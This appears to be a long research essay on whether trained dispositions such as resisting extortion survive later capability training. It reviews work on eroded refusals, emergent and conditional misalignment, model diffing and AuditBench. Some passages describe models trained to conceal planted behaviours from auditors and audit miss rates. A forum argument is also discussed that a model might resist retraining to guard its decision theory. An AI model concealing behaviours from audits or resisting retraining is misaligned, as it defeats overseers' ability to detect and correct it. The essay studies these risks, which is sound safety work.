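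After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct, over 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, it changed 24 answers from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the effect reached well beyond the kind of game in the training. The trained model answered just under 90% of the benchmark's capability questions correctly, so it could still follow the arguments.

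The size of the change depended heavily on the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 after. When asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where most users favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts both before and after. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. A developer who had used only the second question would have missed the change.

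Another question described a survey of the forum's users and asked Kimi to choose between EDT and CDT. The share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% before training to 25.4% after, with about 1,000 samples each time. The benchmark results counted only one answer to this question at each stage, and both answers were EDT. Counting one answer per question can therefore miss a doubling in the rate of CDT answers.

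The researchers claim only that such a shift is possible. They designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that production training would mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general training with several agents might push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, although companies might do far more of it. Training for a preferred decision theory might also easily override the effect. Two leading models that the researchers sampled for comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no sign of this drift, and each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. Someone who helped develop DTBench commented that results like these suggest companies are not yet doing much of the relevant kind of training.

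### Longer reasoning and less cooperation

The Kimi experiment rewarded strategic choices directly, which most capability training does not do. But training a model to reason longer could indirectly change how it treats other agents. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a common pot, which then grows and is divided equally among all players. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping their money.

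*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o play a single round of this game in groups of four. The model cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when the prompt made it reason through 15 steps first. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. The prompt caused this drop, since the weights stayed the same. However, a developer who trains a model to reason step by step by default might get a similar result without rewarding selfishness.

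*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offers some support for this. In repeated public goods games where players could also enforce norms, conventional language models cooperated about as well as people do, while models with enhanced reasoning often failed to sustain cooperation. But the models differed in more than their reasoning training, so we can't conclude that this training caused the gap. Testing the same model before and after such training would be much more informative.

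### Harmless data and lost refusals

Refusing harmful requests is the best-studied case of a behaviour that developers install and later training weakens, though it is not a strategic disposition. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two standard datasets of everyday questions and answers, with the safety-related questions left out. They repeated every run with five random seeds. In every case the trained models fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the originals had.

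The damage varied even between runs that differed only in random seed. After four passes through one dataset, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. A test of one checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to another trained the same way. Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions and found much less damage, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when trained on-policy.

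A much shorter run can be enough. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused almost every harmful request and trained them on 100 harmless examples. Some then complied with up to 85.7% of the harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who checked general knowledge would have seen a mild decline while the refusals collapsed. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety.

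Guo and colleagues found that the models still had an internal signal in favour of refusing, but a stronger signal in favour of complying now overrode it, so the models had not really forgotten how to refuse. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase cut compliance by half without retraining. This is encouraging for a developer who knows that a disposition has gone, because it may be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues also found that low-rank adapters limited the damage from small datasets but gave less protection as the amount of data grew.

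The effect is sometimes smaller. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found only modest damage when they trained on ordinary harmless data. The damage was greater when they trained a model to answer harmless requests it had previously refused. That model also complied more often with harmful requests, although its training had included none.

This transfer was strong only when the behaviour changed a lot and the model couldn't tie the change to a superficial feature of the training inputs. Wang and colleagues compared two datasets, one with such a feature and one without, that the original model refused at almost the same rate. The model complied with 69% of harmful requests after training on the dataset without the feature, and with 5% after training on the dataset with it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

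A strategic disposition could be vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a developer finds that its purchasing agent rejects too many reasonable requests from suppliers and trains it to be more accommodating. The agent might learn a rule about suppliers, or it might learn to give in more readily to anyone, including an extortionist. The experiments on refusals of harmful requests show that such a broad change is possible, although none of them tested how models respond to threats.

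### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The jump from insecure code to this behavior is much larger than the one from harmless requests to harmful ones. Researchers call it emergent misalignment and disagree about what causes it.

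Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after further training on insecure code. The pretrained model and the insecure-code version gave a sample harmful answer similarly high probabilities, while the instruction-trained version gave it a much lower one.

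If that account is right, a developer could get some idea of what would replace a lost disposition by testing the pretrained model. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the same kind of experiment, a version of GPT-4o with no safety training became about as broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers as the safety-trained version did. The erosion of safety training therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

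Developers can suppress emergent misalignment on standard tests, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that it may remain elsewhere. They mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked eight open-ended questions, first on their own and then with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure-code data:

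| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with code formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the good data after the bad data did not solve the problem either. After 10,000 examples of good conversation, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code.

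The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. With 100 answers to each of the eight standard questions, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, but that bound applies only to questions like the standard ones, which don't include the fishing trip.

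These models learned bad behaviour from bad examples, whereas ordinary capability training aims to include none. Dubiński and colleagues point out that some bad examples probably get into real training data anyway, diluted by many more good ones, as in their mixtures. Their setup was small and artificial, and mixing in good data did lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the cue was present. The gap between the columns carries over most clearly to strategic dispositions, because the questions were the same and only the surrounding text changed.

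### Chat tests and agents

A change of setting can matter even when nobody has added bad examples. A model in a chat can do harm only through what it tells a user, but an agent can delete files or send money itself. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky if the agent rushed. For example, a user with a full disk asks the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent should realise that it must not delete important files. All 19 models scored poorly on safety, and they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

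Plaut concludes that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex work as an agent. He did not run matching chat tests on those models, so his results can't show how large the gap between chat and agent work is. *ClawSafety* (2026) also hypothesizes that safety transfers only partly from chat to agents, and cites emergent misalignment as one reason to expect this.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares the two kinds of test more directly, using models trained on synthetic records of agents at work. Some records came from prompts that called for harmful actions, and in one version of the data a filter had removed those actions. The models got worse by similar amounts on standard tests of bias, toxicity, truthfulness and hazardous knowledge, and none lost general knowledge. But they differed clearly in how badly they behaved as agents, and filtering out the harmful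 actions did not remove the misbehaviour.

Every model got worse on those standard tests, but a developer could not have used the results to identify which model would be the most dangerous agent. Similarly, the developer of a negotiating agent might compare several checkpoints on chat questions about threats, find no difference, and release the one most likely to pay when an extortionist interrupts a long task.

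### Behaviour that survives

Some installed behaviours hold up well. After finding that the existing models were unsafe as agents, Plaut trained four of them for safety himself and then trained them again for helpfulness. He expected the second stage to undo most of the first. To measure this, he compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

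A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For example, if the version trained only for helpfulness scores 1.0 on safety and the one trained only for safety scores 2.0, a model that has gone through both stages and scores 1.84 has kept 84% of the gain. Plaut found that his four models kept 84% on average.

Plaut ruled out some easy explanations by testing the models on tasks that were not in their training data and by grading them with a different language model from the one that had graded the training examples. But persistence was more likely because the second stage included a penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model, and because both stages used tasks from the same benchmark. The helpfulness training therefore covered the kind of situation in which he later measured safety. He suggests that safe and helpful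 behaviour may overlap in these tasks, so that safety training had already brought the models close to a good solution for helpfulness. There would be much less overlap between writing better code and resisting extortion.

The strongest evidence for persistence comes from dispositions that models acquire early. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on ordinary web text. For one version, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then gave both models scenarios with two options, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose that option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On a second set of questions, for which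 they had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

Both models then went through the same later training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model now chose the bad option 34% of the time and the better model 9%. Without that instruction, the better model got slightly worse after the later training. The later training included safety examples, but they mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. This is close to what a developer hopes for, where the earlier disposition largely survives later training on other subjects.

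One early tendency lasted, but another reversed under the same later training. Tice and colleagues trained another version with added documents about AI systems that behave badly. Before the later training, this version chose the bad option more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but afterwards it chose the bad option less often.

Tice and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues (2025) on "elasticity", the tendency of models to resist further training and revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining. Elasticity would help a developer whose chosen disposition agrees with what the model learned from web text. If the developer instead installed a disposition later that conflicts with that text, further training might bring the older behaviour back. Giordani's account of emergent misalignment describes such a reversion.

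Behaviours that depend on a particular condition can also survive later training in which that condition never arises. A model trained to stand firm only against serious threats could therefore keep doing so, as intended, after further training that includes no such threats.

### Why an absent input is not a protected one

Training a model on code can change how it responds to threats, even if no threat appears in the data, because the same weights produce both its code and its responses to threats.

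We can work out roughly how much. Let *f*(*x*) be a score for the model's response to an input *x*, and let g(*x*) be its gradient, the list of numbers that tells how much the score would change per unit of change in each weight. A basic training step on *x* moves the weights along g(*x*). If the step is small, the effect on another input *x*′ is approximately

change at *x*′ ≈ change at *x* × [g(*x*) · g(*x*′)] / [g(*x*) · g(*x*)]

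The dot product g(*x*) · g(*x*′) measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular, the response at *x*′ stays the same. Otherwise the response changes, even though *x*′ is not in the training data.

In the earlier two-weight example, the gradients for the angry request and the pure threat are the inputs, (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the ratio is ½. When a training step without replay lowers the response to the request by 0.2, it also lowers the response to the threat by 0.1. Threats are absent from the data, so they contribute no gradient that would correct this drift.

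The same formula allows a disposition to persist, because the dot product may be close to zero if a condition activates features that the later training never uses. The ratio can also have either sign, so training on code could make a model more resistant to threats as easily as less resistant. The effect depends on how much the two kinds of input share inside the network. People are bad at guessing this from the text, and few would have guessed, for example, that insecure code shares much with praise for Nazis.

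Giordani looked for such sharing directly and found a direction in Qwen's activations that both insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects triggered. He also compared gradients for two datasets whose answers contained identical code, one of which presented the flaws as material for teaching or research. The gradients were often perpendicular or opposed, though he subtracted an average from them first, which can exaggerate how opposed two groups look. The results suggest that the overlap depends on more than the words in the answer, but he doesn't regard them as proof that shared directions cause the misbehaviour.

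A developer could calculate the same dot products, but only for threats that somebody has written down. Gradients also change as the weights change, so two inputs that are independent at the start of training may not stay independent.

### What developers can assume by default

A developer therefore has no good reason to assume either that an untested disposition has survived or that it has disappeared. Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse after training on 100 harmless examples, while Plaut found that most of the safety he had trained into his agents remained after a full second stage of training. The difference could come from the models, the training method, how much the tasks overlapped or how the researchers measured the result. None of these experiments installed resistance to threats and then tested it after capability training, so none provides a rate that a developer could use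 for that case.

The published literature may exaggerate how often behaviour shifts, because researchers tend to look where they expect a change, and a surprising change is easier to publish than a finding of no change. But the literature omits any shift that nobody tested for.

The teaching version of the insecure-code data shows how long this can take. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested models trained on it and found no emergent misalignment. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data, mentioned an educational purpose in the test questions, and found a significant amount of emergent misalignment.

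## Can good behaviour in ordinary cases vouch for the rare ones?

People usually judge how someone will act in a rare situation from how they act in ordinary ones. A bank may give a cashier the keys to the vault after she has handled small sums honestly for ten years, because it believes that her honesty explains her record and will still guide her when she is alone with the money. A developer could reason about a language model in the same way. If one principle or character produces the model's behaviour both in routine bargaining and under extortion, a model that passes ordinary tests after capability training has probably kept its response to extortion too.

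This argument relies on some knowledge of what causes a model's answers. The rule of three, used earlier, assumes nothing about the cause, so it gives no information about inputs outside the tested distribution. Someone who knows a little about the cause can reasonably infer more.

### Carlsmith's case for the inference

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a broad version of this argument in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accepts that an AI's good behaviour in training may come from a mix of strange drives that happen to produce it. But he thinks developers have created dispositions that carry over fairly well to new inputs. Real users send more varied requests than a training set can contain, so reliable behaviour in deployment is some evidence that the dispositions carry over. He adds that an AI's good behaviour in unfamiliar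 situations should count as evidence if its bad behaviour does.

Carlsmith compares an AI choosing actions to an image classifier labelling photographs. A classifier may recognise cats in a way no human does and still label most new cat pictures correctly. An AI might be motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. It would still behave honestly in a new situation if the two concepts agreed there. Honest people also disagree about some odd hypothetical cases, and we don't usually expect them to lie in an emergency because of it.

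He also suggests that a disposition to reject certain actions can tolerate small errors better than a goal the AI tries to maximise. A classifier with a slightly wrong concept of a cat will get most photographs right, but a program that searches for the most cat-like image possible may pick one that the concept misjudges. Resisting threats seems to be the easier kind of task, since the model only has to recognise a threat and refuse.

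Carlsmith acknowledges that image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them, but says they can be reliable enough for practical use anyway. That is reasonable when the people supplying the images want them classified correctly. An extortionist, however, wants the model to fail and will keep rewording a threat until it does.

The two problems also require different standards. Carlsmith hopes that if a few instances of an AI misbehave on strange inputs, the many others can help deal with them. But an extortionist who finds one message that works can send it to every instance with the same weights. Carlsmith also makes an exception for scheming, where an AI behaves well to mislead its testers, because an image classifier has no motive to do that.

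### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a developer should learn from a clean set of ordinary tests. Suppose that before testing, the developer is 80% confident that the model's response to rare, serious threats survived capability training. If it did survive, the model will pass the ordinary tests 99% of the time. Let *b* be the chance that a model whose response did not survive would pass them anyway. The developer's confidence after a pass is

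(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × *b*)

| Chance that a model which lost the disposition still passes (*b*) | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 85.0% |
| 99% | 80.0% |

Defenders of ordinary tests think *b* is small, because a model that would give in to a serious extortionist should already be giving in to pushy suppliers. Sceptics think *b* is large, because a model can stop resisting extortionists and still resist pushy suppliers. If *b* is 99%, models that would resist extortion and models that would give in pass equally often, so the test gives no evidence about the rare case.

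Additional ordinary tests can't rule out a weakness that appears only against serious threats. Suppose the 20% chance of loss is split evenly between general weakness and this narrower kind. A generally weak model passes a set of tests 5% of the time, while a model with the narrow weakness passes 99% of the time, as does a model with no loss. One pass raises confidence that there was no loss from 80% to 88.4%, and a second, independent pass raises it to just under 88.9%. Further passes can never raise it above 8/9, because a model with the narrow weakness passes as often as one with no loss. The developer's final confidence therefore depends on how likely a narrow loss was to begin with.

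### Different models that pass the same tests

Many machine learning models that agree on ordinary inputs differ on unusual ones. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained models that differed only in incidental details such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but some did much worse than others on stress tests, such as classifying corrupted images. Several solutions fit the training data, and chance determined which one each model learned.

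In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had required the same moves throughout training, so success in training could not show which goal the agent had learned.

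A developer who trains a model to resist extortion could have the same problem. If every threat in training is rude and comes from a stranger, the model may learn to refuse either extortion or rude strangers. More tests with rude strangers would not show which it had learned, and the difference could first appear when a long-standing business partner makes a polite threat.

A model can also have the right principle but give it too little weight. Carlsmith raises this worry about an AI that is somewhat motivated not to lie but decides that this particular lie is worth telling. He thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea for AIs, so any such motive has to have a finite weight. Suppose a model refuses extortionists when refusing would cost its company less than some limit, and capability training lowers that limit from $10 million to $50,000. If the largest loss in the ordinary tests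 is $10,000, the checkpoints from before and after training both refuse every time. But when an extortionist can do $1 million of damage, the old checkpoint refuses and the new one pays.

This example is a problem for the argument from character. The new checkpoint still follows one consistent principle, both in the ordinary tests and under extortion, but the stakes in the tests are too low to show how strong that principle is. The cashier's ten honest years with small sums leave the same doubt, but a bank has also seen many other cashiers face larger temptations. A developer has no comparable record for a new checkpoint.

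### Evidence that models act on a principle

These cases show that a narrow loss is possible. The defender needs evidence that models often have a general principle rather than separate habits. Useful evidence comes from situations where the usual reason for good behaviour disappears.

The last round of a repeated game is such a situation. In earlier rounds, a player may cooperate only because the other player could retaliate later. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who cares only about its own payoff should defect. Human subjects typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated more than half the time. Their written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit throughout, which the paper interprets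 as a sign that training had made cooperation valuable to them for its own sake.

This supports the defender, because the models' cooperation in earlier rounds carried over to a round with different incentives. But cooperation in the paper varied between developers and between generations of models, so the result may not apply to the next checkpoint. A general principle can also produce the wrong response to a threat. For example, a model that values mutual benefit might pay an extortionist because refusing would leave both sides worse off. The developer therefore needs to know which principle the model has.

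A better test would leave whole kinds of situation out of training and then try the model on them. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) trained small models to combine beliefs about uncertain outcomes with the values of those outcomes. It first asked for a model's beliefs, then kept the evidence the same and varied only the payoffs and the wording. It also kept some subject areas, wordings and entire classes of payoffs out of the training data, since a model can do well on familiar formats without having learned the procedure.

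A developer could adapt this design to estimate *b* by training several models to resist threats, leaving some classes of threat out of that training, and then putting every model through capability training. If 20 of the resulting checkpoints give in to the omitted threats and 14 of those pass the ordinary tests, the estimate of *b* is 70%. This estimate would apply to the omitted classes and perhaps to similar ones, but the classes researchers think to omit may be easier to resist than those an adversary invents.

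### Why coupling cuts both ways

Two behaviours are coupled when a change in one tends to come with a change in the other. In the Kimi experiment, for example, training on short games between copies also changed the model's answers to abstract questions about decision theory. Coupling helps the defender, because a model that has lost its resistance to threats is more likely to fail ordinary tests too. But it also gives later training more ways to damage that resistance.

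The following invented figures show both effects. As before, a model that kept its resistance passes the ordinary tests 99% of the time.

| How behaviours are coupled | Confidence before testing | Chance that a model which lost its resistance passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything loosely | 95% | 90% | 95.4% |
| Everything tightly | 70% | 5% | 97.9% |
| Bargaining tightly with threats, code loosely with both | 95% | 5% | 99.7% |

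If a model's behaviours are loosely coupled, training on code probably does no harm to its resistance to threats, but passing ordinary tests is almost no evidence that the resistance survived. Tight coupling makes a pass strong evidence, but it also makes the training much riskier. A developer therefore can't argue that the training is safe because code has little to do with threats, and then treat a coding test as evidence about threats.

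The last row is the best case for a developer, and it is consistent. Routine bargaining and extortion both involve demands, offers and refusals, so they could easily depend on the same features of the network, while code depends mostly on others. If so, ordinary bargaining tests would be informative after training on code. They would be less reassuring after training on negotiations or on teams of agents, because that training would change the features the tests rely on. It could also teach the model how to behave in familiar bargaining situations without teaching it the underlying principle.

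### Would a more capable model work it out for itself?

A defender might say that none of this matters much, because capability training also makes the model better at reasoning. Even if it loses a trained response to threats, a sufficiently capable model could work out the right policy when it needs one. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* similarly proposes leaving open questions in decision theory to an AI, which should answer them at least as well as its builder and behave sensibly in the meantime. Nobody would have to choose between CDT and EDT beforehand, because the AI would choose the action with the highest expected score, where the score is how good a person would judge that action to be after idealised reflection.

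The proposal moves the problem to a different disposition, because the developer now needs the AI to keep deferring to that idealised judgment after further training. It also assumes that the AI can predict that judgment well. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni says that current models have mostly reasoned poorly about such improvements, even with a lot of context. This evidence is anecdotal and covers one difficult subject. He also thinks it is unclear whether ordinary capability progress will extend to careful reasoning about new ways to bargain.

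A more serious difficulty is that a CDT agent responding to a threat can't change the threatener's forecast of its response, because that forecast was made earlier. If conceding costs $1 million and refusing costs $5 million, with no later effects, the agent concedes, however carefully it reasons. An FDT agent with the same information may refuse, for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. So whether a capable model concludes that it should refuse can depend on the disposition that the developer is worried about losing.

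Extra knowledge can even change what an agent does while its decision theory stays the same. In the Kimi experiment's game, each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. An EDT agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be the kind that always cooperates or always defects. Its choice would prove that its copy chooses the same, so it expects 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and it cooperates.

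Now suppose the agent has tested itself thousands of times and is certain that it cooperates in exactly half of such games. Its choice in this game then gives it no new information about its copy. Cooperating is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 and defecting is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so the agent defects. If its copy reasons the same way, both get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related criticism that EDT's followers can expect to suffer from learning more about their environments or their own dispositions. Testing the less informed agent would have misled the developer about the better informed one, although both follow EDT.

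### Do attitudes to decision theory correct themselves?

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, attitudes about decision theory do not correct themselves. This counts against the idea that a capable agent might notice over time that its decision theory was losing it money and replace it, even if reasoning within a single conversation comes too late. DiGiovanni, who credits the agenda's claim to Cooper and colleagues, therefore asks how much the attitudes of early AIs and their builders might shape what later AIs do, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

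Comparing a decision theory with a factual belief helps explain the claim. An agent that wrongly expects dry weather is surprised when it rains, which gives it a reason to change its mind. A CDT agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem gets the $1,000 it expected and isn't surprised that one-boxers are richer. An EDT agent that takes one box gets the $1 million it expected and sees no reason to reconsider either. Both agents can know all the facts about who gets paid and still disagree about which choice was rational.

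An agent can also use a decision theory to evaluate that same theory. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, it is a permissible choice of decision theory. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test and argues that this counts against them. So an agent could discover some faults in its decision theory by using the theory's own standards. But passing the test doesn't show that a theory is correct, because a mistaken theory can also meet its own standards.

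CDT fails the test. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, it advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but to keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. A CDT agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure therefore has a reason to do so, which counts against the claim that attitudes never correct themselves. But the value of this correction depends on what the agent would change into. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), it would adopt a rule that forever judges actions by what they could have caused from the moment of the change.

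Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. If a predictor examines it on Wednesday, the rewrite can influence her forecast, so the new agent takes one box and gets the million. If she examined it on Monday, her forecast was fixed before the change, so the new agent still takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. Extortion could work similarly. The agent would make itself resist opponents who study it after the change, but it would have no such reason to resist one who based a forecast on a copy of the weights stolen on Monday.

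Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case in which CDT recommends no change. Two copies of an agent already exist, and each can rewrite itself. Each treats the other's decision as causally independent of its own, so neither takes into account that if it rewrites itself, the other will too. Language models are often in this position, since many instances of a checkpoint run at once. Most also can't change their own weights, so an instance could usually get a different decision theory only by persuading the developer to train it.

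The forum post *Decision Theory Guarding is Sufficient for Scheming* argues that a model might resist such training. If a model has a goal that extends beyond its current task, it has a reason to keep its decision theory when it expects training to replace it with one that it thinks would serve that goal less well. One reader replied that CDT agents often want to become more like EDT agents. Another pointed out that the agents they would choose to become still differ greatly from EDT agents in many cases of cooperation without causal contact.

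Such resistance could in principle preserve a disposition that the developer wanted. But the model would have to recognise that the training was about to change its decision theory, and training on code gives little sign of that. Resistance would also protect a bad decision theory as readily as a good one. A developer who relied on it would be depending on a model that interferes with its own training.

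Successful self-correction would create a different problem. *Why reflective stability is important* argues that once an AI replaces a bad decision theory with a better one, any assurance that depended on the old theory no longer holds. For example, a developer might test a CDT agent thoroughly and find it safe because it ignores offers from its copies. If the agent then reasons its way to FDT, it may respond better to threats, but it may also start accepting those offers.

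## What can a wider search and a look inside the model add?

Since a developer can't count on a capable model to repair a lost disposition by itself, someone has to look for the loss in the trained model. Written probes miss whatever their writers failed to imagine, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the same limit in safety benchmarks. But a developer who has kept the old checkpoint can compare it with the new one to look for changes.

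### Searching for disagreements

The developer first lists the features that can vary between threat scenarios, such as the size of the demand, the threatener's tone and the stage of the task at which the threat arrives. Eight features with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. A program turns a combination into a scenario, gives it to both checkpoints and records each one's probability of conceding. It then varies the scenarios where the two probabilities differ most and repeats the process.

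Suppose capability training has made the model concede when eight features, each with five possible values, all take particular values. A random sample of 3,000 scenarios has less than a 1% chance of including that combination. If each of those values also raises the probability of conceding a little on its own, a search can find the combination in 33 scenarios. It starts with any scenario, tries the other four values of each feature in turn, and keeps the value that gives the widest gap between the checkpoints. But if the model responds normally until all eight values are present, partial matches don't widen the gap, and the search does no better than random sampling.

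The program also has to score the right kind of difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes an attempt to find behavioural changes by locating the words on which two models disagreed most. The attempt mostly turned up low-level differences, such as one model using headings where the other used bold text. A search for lost resistance to threats should therefore score whether the model concedes, however it words its answer.

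Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* suggests a way to make rare changes easier to see, which is to exaggerate the difference that training made to the model's output scores. For a choice between conceding and refusing, the calculation in its simplest form is

amplified odds = new odds × (new odds / old odds)^α

where α sets how much to exaggerate. In the earlier example, where the chance of conceding rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, α = 1 gives amplified odds of about 1, or a 50% chance, so a few sampled answers would reveal the change. The amplified rate is not the model's real rate, and the developer still has to supply a scenario in which the change shows.

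A search over thousands of scenarios will also find differences that are only noise. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, deal with this by separating discovery from testing. They group related prompts and collect answers from both models. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A second language model then scores answers to new prompts without being told which model wrote them, and a statistical correction keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%.

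To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. They then compared it with the same model without the instruction, using prompts about the other 35 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. But a persona affects answers on many subjects, so it should be easier to find than a changed response to extortion.

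They also see it as an advantage that the method reports nothing when a change has no bearing on the prompts. This avoids false alarms, but a developer who gets an empty report can't tell whether the model is unchanged or the prompts were irrelevant to the change.

A disagreement that persists in fresh samples shows that the response to that scenario has changed. If the search finds no disagreement, the developer can say only that this search, with these features and this budget, found none. To say more, the developer needs to know how often the search detects a real change.

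### Measuring how much an audit misses

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this for automated auditors. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

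The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. This improvement supports the case for a wider search. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger form of training against confession.

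If these rates applied to lost resistance to threats, the developer could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an audit that finds nothing should raise their confidence that the disposition survived. The table assumes that the developer starts out 80% confident, as in the earlier calculation, and that an audit never reports a loss that hasn't happened.

| Audit | Share of planted behaviours found | Confidence after finding nothing |
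|---|---|---|
| Hardest models, average across tools | 22.2% | 83.7% |
| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 86.1% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 90.5% |

The true figures for resistance to threats could be higher, because a developer who suspects a particular loss has an easier job than an agent that must guess among all possible faults, and because capability training doesn't usually teach a model to hide what it has lost. They could also be lower, because conceding to extortion doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, as several of the planted behaviours do.

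The planted behaviour most like a strategic disposition depended on who was asking. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When it could have the model write the *user's* messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated that clue.

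This worked because the training data contained such users. If training on code removed a model's resistance to threats, it would not also teach the model to invent extortionists, so the developer would have to think of them.

Repeating the same audit may add little, for the same reason that repeating ordinary tests adds little. The chat-only agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 audits of one model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

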